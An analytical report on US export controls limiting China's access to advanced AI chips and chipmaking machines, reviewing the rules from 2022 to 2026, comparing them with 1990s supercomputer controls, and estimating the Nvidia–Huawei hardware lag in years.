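# How long hardware and software gaps last as a basis for AI export controls

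## What the export controls restrict, and why computing power is the target

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines used to make those chips. Exporters of controlled items need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. The Bureau normally refuses licences for the best chips. Chinese firms can respond by designing their own chips, writing the software those chips need, and connecting many weaker chips together. How much the controls achieve therefore depends on how long each of these responses takes.

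### The hardware

AI models consist of very large tables of numbers, and using them means multiplying those tables together. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, suit the task because they do many multiplications at once, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its H100 and H200 chips belong to the Hopper generation, and the faster Blackwell generation followed in 2024. In China, the main rival is Huawei's Ascend line.

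A chip has to wait when the numbers it multiplies don't arrive from memory fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory in layers right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it.

The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology that a factory uses. Node names such as "7 nm" (nanometres) once described a physical dimension and are now little more than labels, but a smaller number still means a newer node and denser circuits. The decisive step in manufacturing is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never shipped one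 to China. Chinese factories use the previous type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can print finer patterns than their makers intended if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but doing so raises costs and causes more defects.

Programs run on the chip through a layer of software. Nvidia's is CUDA, a set of tools and ready-made routines that the company has developed for almost two decades and most AI researchers use. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer.

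Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts its examples well. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on a training cluster, which is thousands of AI chips connected by fast links. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation for each answer, but a service with millions of users does it all day. The same chips can do both, so a country that is short of them has to choose between training new models and serving users of existing ones.

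### Why officials chose computing power

The official reasons for the controls are military. When it issued the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) listed weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses among the uses of advanced computing that it wanted to prevent. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave AI a larger place. The Bureau argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Because the same chips train weapons models and shopping assistants, controls on them also affect commercial developers.

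An AI model requires data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but algorithms are harder to restrict than chips because they can be emailed across a border or learned from a published paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists properties, drawn from earlier work, that set computing power apart. It is detectable, because big training runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can deny others access by withholding chips. It is quantifiable, because anyone who knows the number and type of chips can calculate how many operations they perform.

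Exclusion works only if there are few sellers, and there are very few. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, three companies supply the memory and one supplies the EUV machines. All of these companies are in the United States or in places with close ties to it. However, the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most capable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The controls can therefore slow or cap China's existing AI industry, but they can hardly prevent China from having one.

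The last reason to target computing power is that better models have needed more of it. The amount used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, as Ansari notes, and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chips have improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, doubled every 1.43 years. At these rates, the computing power used for training grows 64-fold in three years, while a single chip becomes a little over four times faster. The remaining factor of about 15 has to come mostly from more chips and longer runs, so limiting the number of chips matters as well as limiting their quality.

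Computing power is still a proxy for a model's capability. A developer who finds a more efficient training method gets a better model from the same hardware, and customs checks cannot prevent that. Ansari adds a more practical weakness. Chip controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it is shipped on through a third country, and keep a barred customer from renting equivalent power or combining many less powerful chips. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

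### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first companies affected were Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. In late August 2022 both were notified that certain chips would need a licence for China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The general rule followed on 7 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It added advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to the list of controlled goods. It also covered equipment and supplies for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors meant nodes of 16 or 14 nm and below. The rule applies to some foreign-made products too, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American tools or software can fall under US law.

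The Bureau of Industry and Security gave almost no warning of the controls. In 2023, it replied to critics that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on two of its products and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test of link speed and set thresholds in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits, because it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The main threshold was 4,800. A second test, based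 on TPP per unit of chip area, was meant to catch smaller chips that buyers might combine.

The same revision extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In 2026 the Bureau confirmed the requirement for these companies in guidance that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* summarises.

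In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese company that could make a good processor would therefore still have to find its own memory for it.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with countries placed in tiers, and for the first time controlled the weights (the numerical settings) of certain advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May, the Trump administration announced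 that it would not enforce the framework.

Policy on individual chips then changed several times. Nvidia had designed the H20, a much slower Hopper chip, to stay under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to export the H20 anyway. In July it promised to grant those licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The reversal went further for the H200, a far stronger chip. Late in 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, the Bureau began judging each application on its merits instead of presuming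 refusal. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The conditions limit a maker's shipments of any one product to China to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Exports may not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Because of this testing, chips from Taiwan pass through American customs on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

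Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held the chips back to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. For this chip, the Chinese government had become at least as great an obstacle as the American government.

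The latest rule covers advanced chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent buyers from getting round the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP, the power of about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China or a few other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau also now requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia,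 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a risk of diversion, though many American-owned buyers there are exempt. It formally repealed most of the diffusion framework, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

### What is in force, and what Congress is weighing

As of early December 2026, applications to sell Blackwell chips to China face a presumption of refusal. Exporters may get licences for the H200 and weaker controlled chips, though Nvidia has stopped shipping under the licences it has. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the more advanced chipmaking machines and large-scale renting of computing power through foreign data centres remain controlled.

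Nearly all of this is regulation, which a president can loosen as quickly as the January rule did. Congress is trying to fix part of it in law. In July lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

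- The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and from Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

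Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the bill on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act by then. For example, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. The 18 months in the Overwatch Act are short by chipmaking standards but slightly longer than Nvidia's fastest chips have taken to double in speed.

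### Chips and the means of making them

Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the Bureau's stated aim as restricting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips. These two restrictions have been part of the controls from the beginning, but they work on different timescales.

A ban on chips takes effect on the day shipments stop, but buyers evade it from the start, because a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase and can be used remotely from another continent. The ban matters less as Chinese factories make better chips, and it withholds nothing once they sell equally good ones in sufficient numbers. But the leading chips also keep improving, so a fixed TPP limit becomes stricter every year without any new rule. At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip that matches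 the best on the market today will have a quarter of the best chip's speed in about three years.

A ban on chipmaking machines acts slowly, because Chinese factories can keep using the ones they already have for many years if spare parts and engineers keep coming. That is why servicing became a point of dispute in the MATCH Act. But the ban is much harder to evade than a ban on chips. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's staff to install it, and to replace it China has to build its own industry for the lenses, light sources and precision parts. Failure would also do more damage. A licensed batch of H200s adds a fixed amount of computing power, which loses value as newer chips appear, whereas a machine adds to output every year it runs. If China can make the machines itself, it can in time make the chips too, and both bans lose their effect.

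## The argument for controls and the premises about time it depends on

The argument for the controls is that AI will strengthen the countries that lead in it, and that withholding the best chips and the machines that make them should keep China behind for a time. American officials have said much more about how far ahead they want to be than about how long they expect to stay there.

### Six premises

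Officials usually state the conclusion without the steps, so the list below is a reconstruction. Each item gives a premise and what follows if it is false.

1. Computing power largely determines what a country's AI can do. If better methods can take the place of chips, the controls cost American companies sales and slow China very little.
2. Controls can keep the chips from Chinese developers. If smugglers and foreign data centres supply most of what the rules withhold, the controls only make computing power more expensive in China.
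3. Chinese factories cannot replace the withheld chips for some number of years. If they can, the ban on chips withholds nothing, and American companies have given up a large market to Chinese competitors.
4. Immature software widens the shortfall, because programs get less useful work out of Chinese chips. If the software matures, the shortfall shrinks to the difference in hardware. The policy can survive that, with a smaller margin.
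5. Developers cannot make up for weak or scattered chips by joining many of them together. If they can, a limit on the speed of each chip achieves little, and only a limit on the total supply matters.
6. The time gained is worth what it costs. If it isn't, the policy is a mistake even if everything else on the list is true.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 together determine how much computing power China can use. That is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the rated speed of each, multiplied by utilisation, the share of the rated speed that does useful work. Because these factors multiply, several moderate shortfalls make a very large one. In an invented example, a country with a third as many chips as its rival, each a third as fast, and two-thirds the utilisation has about 7 per cent of its rival's usable computing power. A strong factor can also make up for a weak one. Four times as many chips,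 each a quarter as fast, provide the same usable computing power if the links between them don't lower utilisation.

The premise about computing power came under attack in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1. The model was comparable to OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, and DeepSeek charged about 4 per cent of OpenAI's price. Because DeepSeek had limited access to good chips, its success suggested that chips might matter less than Washington thought. *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon afterwards by the research firm Rhodium Group, rejects that conclusion because developers with more chips can adopt the same efficient methods and use them to build still larger models. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that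 money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Rhodium's answer works if the danger depends on the distance between the two countries, but less well if it depends on China reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough to help design a particular weapon. With more efficient methods, China could reach that level using fewer chips, whatever the leader does with its larger stock.

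The first version of the rules exempted fast chips with slow links. This exemption depended on the premise that buyers would struggle to combine such chips into a powerful training cluster. DeepSeek built such a cluster with one of the exempt chips, Nvidia's H800. According to ICLE, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication with other chips.

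Whether the time gained justifies the controls depends on when AI becomes decisive, and ICLE contrasts two forecasts. If AI able to transform economies and armed forces arrives within two or three years, a shortage of chips will limit how much of it China can run, even if Chinese developers build or copy the models. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will have cost Nvidia revenue while speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The number of years China needs to replace the chips therefore matters only in comparison with the years left before AI reaches that point. ICLE takes no side, but it notes that the analyst Ben Thompson would drop the ban on finished chips and tighten the one on chipmaking machines, which is a sensible choice for someone who expects a long contest.

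### How large a lead, and for how long

The clearest official figure for the intended lead predates the controls. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert body that Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, proposed in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that the United States aim to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. In remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduces, the commission's co-chair Bob Work said the country already had such a lead. But much of the hardware came from Taiwan, and Work warned that if China absorbed the island, the United States might go from two generations ahead to two behind.

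A generation is not a unit of time, but a later estimate gives a rough conversion. ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank, put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, about five years behind TSMC. It quoted the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, who said Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Together, these figures make a generation about two and a half years. A follower can stay five years behind indefinitely if the leader keeps moving at the same speed, so a five-year lag does not mean that China will catch up in five years. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, counted differently, describing Chinese chipmaking as "several generations" behind.

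The commission therefore aimed to keep competitors some distance behind. NSCAI wrote that controls should slow their progress, "not stop them in their tracks". It also drafted an executive order that would require any new control to take account of the likely cost and time for a rival to build its own alternative. That calls for a forecast of how long a rival would take, but the commission gave none. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the summary of the same chapter, says only that well-run controls can sustain existing defence advantages "over long periods of time".

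The commission's proposals were also narrower than the controls that followed. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse to sell China EUV machines and the better DUV machines. For AI chips, it proposed reporting requirements and limits on their use in mass surveillance. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably damage the American chip industry substantially.

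The goal changed on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first general export control rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022), who was President Biden's adviser, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this no longer suited the circumstances and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column published at the time by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the passage on protecting technology the administration's most explicit statement so far of its change of policy.

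An analyst can check whether a two-generation lead still exists, and an official can defend it as enough. A lead "as large as possible" sets no threshold, so no size of lead would justify relaxing the controls or prove that they had failed. Sullivan gave no number of years either. He cited the sanctions on Russia earlier that year as evidence that export controls could harm an adversary and, in time, weaken its forces on the battlefield. Because this argument is about damage, it can hold even if the delay turns out to be short.

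When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained its October 2022 rule, it added reasons for the controls but gave no duration. The only future dates or periods it mentioned concerned China's plans. Beijing intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American intelligence agencies expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The Bureau also cited an "urgent need" to act when it skipped the usual public comment period for the machine controls, although these would take years to have their full effect.

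By mid-2025 Sullivan had left office but described the purpose in similar terms. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the controls give America "a distinct advantage at the frontier" and that it should try to sustain that advantage. He treated transformative AI within a couple of years as a possibility serious enough to base policy on, though not as a certainty. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that the aim had changed. Labenz said supporters first wanted to deny China certain advanced military uses of AI, then the ability to build frontier models at all, and by 2025 some hoped only that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan replied that the basic logic had not changed, since a country should not give its competitor an input for military advantage.

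These aims require different things. Denying China a military use of AI requires keeping it below some level of ability for as long as the danger lasts. Running ten times as many AI workers as China requires only that total US computing power stay many times larger than China's. The United States could meet that goal even if China had excellent chips and models, so long as Chinese factories made too few of the chips.

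### The assumptions behind the policy of early 2025

Rhodium Group drew up a list of its own just after the Biden administration published its framework for licensing AI chips worldwide. It found five assumptions in American policy:

- Chip controls will throttle China's own chip production and widen the American lead in AI hardware.
- Controls can confine Chinese AI competition to China's home market.
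- The United States can use its dominance in AI technology to make other countries dependent on it and to set conditions on their access to computing power.
- It can protect the billions that its companies invest in frontier models, and stop rivals from free-riding on the results.
- Demand for energy will grow exponentially along with demand for AI, and will require a huge increase in power supply.

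Only the first of these five assumptions is directly about how fast China can replace what the controls withhold. The assumption about the home market, that demand from Chinese customers will overwhelm SMIC and leave Huawei few chips to sell abroad, builds on the first. None of the five covers software or the joining of chips, although both affect how much work China can get out of the chips it makes.

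Rhodium's analysis also contains the closest thing to an official forecast. According to Rhodium, the Bureau was betting that chipmakers in the United States and allied countries would extend their manufacturing lead "over the next two years" as they adopted new transistor designs, new ways of stacking memory and ASML's next EUV machines. Officials also expected the effect of the controls to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China could not buy, became the standard elsewhere by 2026. These claims can be checked against events, which makes them more useful than "as large as possible". But they are Rhodium's account of what officials believed, and they describe how the lead would grow over two years without estimating when China might close it.

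Rhodium doubted that the first assumption would hold without more help from allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies' engineers service machines in Chinese factories. Rhodium argued that if the aim was to gain time, SMIC was reducing that time by improving its process with foreign support.

### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States had restricted computing power before, and the people who studied that policy were more explicit about its time limits. Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed approval to send almost any computer to a communist country. Mass-produced personal computers made this rule impossible to enforce, and the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them in January 1985. Controls on the most powerful machines continued. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to restrict these machines jointly. They first kept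 a list of the ten or so fastest models, then replaced it in 1991 with a limit of 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure that adjusted for the length of the numbers involved, much as TPP does today.

The Commerce Department later paid for a study of whether the policy still made sense. The resulting Stanford University report, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), identified three premises behind the policy. The first was that some problems of great importance to national security could be solved well only with powerful computers. The second was that some countries of concern had the scientific and military skill to work on such problems. The third was that the computers had features that made control possible. If either of the first two was false, the policy had no justification, and if the third was false, it could not work.

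Goodman and colleagues used these premises to build a test in which a control threshold makes sense only between two limits. The lower bound of controllability is the speed below which governments cannot stop computers from spreading. It depends on what the countries of concern can build and how easily they can get machines from elsewhere. Computers are harder to control if they are small, made in large numbers, sold by many companies through many channels, or built so that owners can add processors later. The upper bound is the lowest speed needed for the next group of important military tasks. As the lower bound rises past one group of tasks, the policy has to move to the next, until no important tasks are left to protect.

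In mid-1995 the lower bound stood at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, needed at least about 10,000. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, controls could protect the research tasks for about two years and the operational ones for less than five. They therefore wanted the government to recalculate both bounds at least once a year. They also suspected that most of the military uses were already possible on computers that no one could control, or would be by 2000.

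According to Georgia Tech's description of *Building on the Basics*, the study became much of the basis for the policy change that President Clinton announced in October 1995, which sorted countries into four tiers and took effect the following January. GAO (1998), a report from Congress's audit agency, recorded the study's judgement that controlling computers below 7,000 Mtops would cost too much and become less and less effective. In 1998 a second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It found that it was becoming hard to name a military task that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that a feasible control would severely delay. In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (Reinsch 1998), the official then in charge of export controls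 told senators that the administration's policy had to start from the effect of "rapid technological progress" on controlling such computers, "like it or not".

The government kept raising the limit. Goodman and colleagues give the early figures, and the later ones come from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

| Date | Limit in Mtops | What it applied to |
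|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | US–Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same countries |

The legal meaning of the limit changed in 1996, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten and a half years, doubling about every 13 months. Some of the increase followed the progress of single computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, noted that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops. Ordinary office machines had reached the speeds that the Stanford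 study had aimed to keep from foreign weapons designers nine years earlier.

Clusters also undermined the controls. A cluster is a set of independent computers that a network and shared software combine into one machine, with each computer working on part of a problem at the same time. The rules applied to each computer separately, so a buyer who could not get one above the limit could buy a hundred below it and connect them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason. Goodman and colleagues had seen the problem in 1995 and recommended studying it, but they had hardly included clusters in their own figures.

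The government responded to clustering by raising the limit to 85,000 Mtops in January 2001. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepted that clusters were spreading but found the increase poorly justified, because the President's report had not covered all the military uses of computers at the new level or their implications for national security. A year later the government more than doubled the limit again, and GAO made a similar complaint. The policy continued even though confidence in it had fallen. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law that required licences, notifications and checks for such exports.

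### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Like the supercomputer rules, the AI chip rules set a fixed limit on theoretical speed in an industry where speed keeps rising. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete in the same year that the United States and Japan agreed on a threshold of 195 Mtops. In January 2026, the Bureau set a ceiling for case-by-case licences that was more than four times the main TPP limit of 27 months earlier. Supercomputer limits rose about as fast in the 1990s, but they rose because buyers could get the computing power anyway. The AI chip limit rose for different reasons, after a presidential summit, and buyers still need a licence.

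The weakness that GAO found in 2000 also applies to a limit on each chip. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres avoids it by counting the total TPP that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. The Bureau has no such means of counting inside China. But training a large model is harder to divide among chips than many calculations that people ran on clusters in 2000, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Slow links therefore waste much more of the chips' time.

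The Stanford test of controllability gives a mixed result for AI chips and a much better one for the machines that make them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites quantity as well as size, because chips are produced by the million and chipmaking machines in small lots. Chips pass one part of the test because very few companies make the best ones. Personal computers in the 1990s, by contrast, came from manufacturers all over the world, so no agreement between two governments could contain them.

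Export officials call this question foreign availability. If an equivalent product is available elsewhere, a ban loses the exporter a sale, but the buyer still gets the product. For supercomputers, the alternatives were Japanese and European machines and, later, clusters of ordinary computers. For AI chips, the main alternative is China's own chips, so foreign availability is now almost the same question as the premise about domestic replacement. Chinese chips also have to be available in quantity. A few thousand good ones would prove that Huawei can design them, but would not replace the millions that Chinese companies would otherwise buy.

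CSIS also thinks the older comparison with the Soviet Union is misleading. Many of the technologies the West withheld during the Cold War were physically large and changed slowly, while chips are small and change fast. The Soviet Union bought little from the United States apart from grain, whereas Chinese and Western supply chains are thoroughly intertwined. China is also far better at innovation than it was. CSIS concludes that chip controls are at best a "short-term palliative", but does not say how many years that means.

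The biggest difference favours the controls: the computing needs of frontier AI keep rising, while those of the military tasks in the Stanford test stayed fixed as ordinary computers got faster. Once a country could run a weapons simulation on machines that nobody could control, the restriction no longer served a purpose for that task, even if American computers kept improving. AI developers, however, use each increase in computing power to train larger models and serve more users. If the best models need ten times as much computing power in two years, a Chinese developer who by then has today's American capacity will still be short. The upper bound rises along with the lower one, so controls on AI chips could stay useful for much longer than the supercomputer controls did. This argument does not apply to tasks that need only a fixed level of AI capability, such as recognising vehicles in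 drone footage. Controls can delay those uses only until ordinary hardware is good enough to run them.

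## How a gap is measured in multiples and in years

The argument for the controls is about time, but most published comparisons of American and Chinese hardware use multiples, such as one chip being seven times as fast as another or one company producing 25 times as much computing power. A performance ratio is how many times as much the leader's chip or total output can compute as the follower's at one date. A time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. A growing ratio does not necessarily mean that the follower is falling further behind in years.

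### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose that the leader's chips double in speed every year and that the follower matches them three years later. The leader is always three doublings ahead, so the ratio of its chips' speed to the follower's stays at 8. If the leader starts doubling every nine months and the follower stays three years behind, the leader will double four times in those three years, and the ratio will climb to 16. In general, when the lag is constant, the ratio equals the leader's growth over the length of the lag, so it rises whenever the leader's recent progress has been faster than its earlier progress.

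The same reasoning turns a ratio into a lag:

lag = log₂(ratio) × the leader's doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the number of doublings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares Nvidia's B300, the fastest of the Blackwell chips, with the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026. On 4-bit numbers, the B300 is rated at 13.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) and the Ascend 950 at 2 petaflops. The ratio is 6.75, or about 2.75 doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time of 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips gives a lag of about 3.9 years.

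Nvidia took 3.9 years to get from the Ascend 950's level to the B300's, but Huawei may move at a different pace. It plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, which are about a year apart. If it did that and then kept doubling at the same pace, it would pass 13.5 petaflops in 2029, roughly four years after Nvidia.

### Where the doubling time comes from

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by β. They used each chip's peak theoretical speed because no benchmark covers the whole period. Peak speeds overstate every chip's performance, since a GPU can run at its top clock rate only briefly before it overheats. This has little effect on the growth rate as long as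 old and new chips fall short of their peaks by similar proportions.

The doubling time of 1.43 years is for 16-bit arithmetic across all 102 chips. For the fastest chip of each year, it was 1.32 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, doubled only every 3.4 years. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with the faster memory, moves 4 terabytes per second and the B300 moves 8. Since Nvidia's chips took about 3.4 years to double in bandwidth, this ratio of 2 represents a lag of about 3.4 years, nearly as long as the lag for the ratio of 6.75 in arithmetic.

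The number of years a given ratio converts to depends heavily on the doubling time. Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss two other estimates of the pace of progress, which they consider misleading. The table applies all the estimates to the same ratio.

| Basis of the doubling time | Doubling time | Lag for a ratio of 6.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's law | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Fastest Nvidia chip of each year | 1.32 years | 3.6 years |
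| All 102 Nvidia chips | 1.43 years | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's earlier studies of many makers' chips | 2.25 years | 6.2 years |

Epoch AI's earlier studies covered 170 devices, including some that few AI developers use, and analysed the newer circuits for matrix arithmetic separately from the older ones. They found that 16-bit speed grew 36 per cent a year, against 62 per cent in the MIT study. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, errs in the other direction by overstating growth. It puts Nvidia's gain between 2016 and 2024 at a thousandfold, but compares 16-bit operations on the old chip with 4-bit operations on the new one.

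### Number formats and the ratio of 17.5

Chips usually double their speed when the numbers they compute with are half as long. This can be a real gain, because AI models often tolerate the lower precision, especially when they are running rather than being trained. But chip designers can halve the length only a few times before they run out of bits.

Chips usually do twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but Nvidia's B300 does about three times as many. At 8 bits, the B300 has 4.5 petaflops and the Ascend 950 has 1, so the ratio falls from 6.75 at 4 bits to 4.5, and the formula gives a gap of 3.1 years instead of 3.9.

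A gap can also be measured in years without a growth rate, by finding the leader's chip that is about as fast as the follower's and counting the years between their releases. At 8 bits the Ascend 950 is only about half as fast as the H100, which began shipping in 2022, so by this method Huawei is more than four years behind. The formula gives too short a gap here because Nvidia's 8-bit speed grew only 2.3-fold between the H100 and the B300, well below the long-run trend.

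For next year, the formula instead overstates the gap. Epoch AI expects the ratio between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. That is 4.1 doublings, or 5.9 years by the formula. Matching release dates still gives about four years, because Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

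About four years is a better estimate of the lag than 5.9 years. The ratio of 17.5 includes the gain from moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, while the MIT study's doubling time of 1.43 years comes from 16-bit arithmetic and leaves that gain out. Nvidia's H100 reached about 2 petaflops at 8 bits in 2022, and Rubin is rated at 35 petaflops at 4 bits. Measured at the lowest precision each chip supports, Nvidia's speed therefore doubled about once a year over four years. The MIT study's trend accounts for a gain of about 7 times in that period, and the remaining factor of 2.5 is close to what the B300 gains by going from 8 bits to 4.

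Date matching also has weaknesses. Chips arrive a year or two apart, future dates are company plans, and the measured lag depends on the choice of format. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei plans no chip with more processing performance than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 of 2022, so this comparison gives a lag of about five years.

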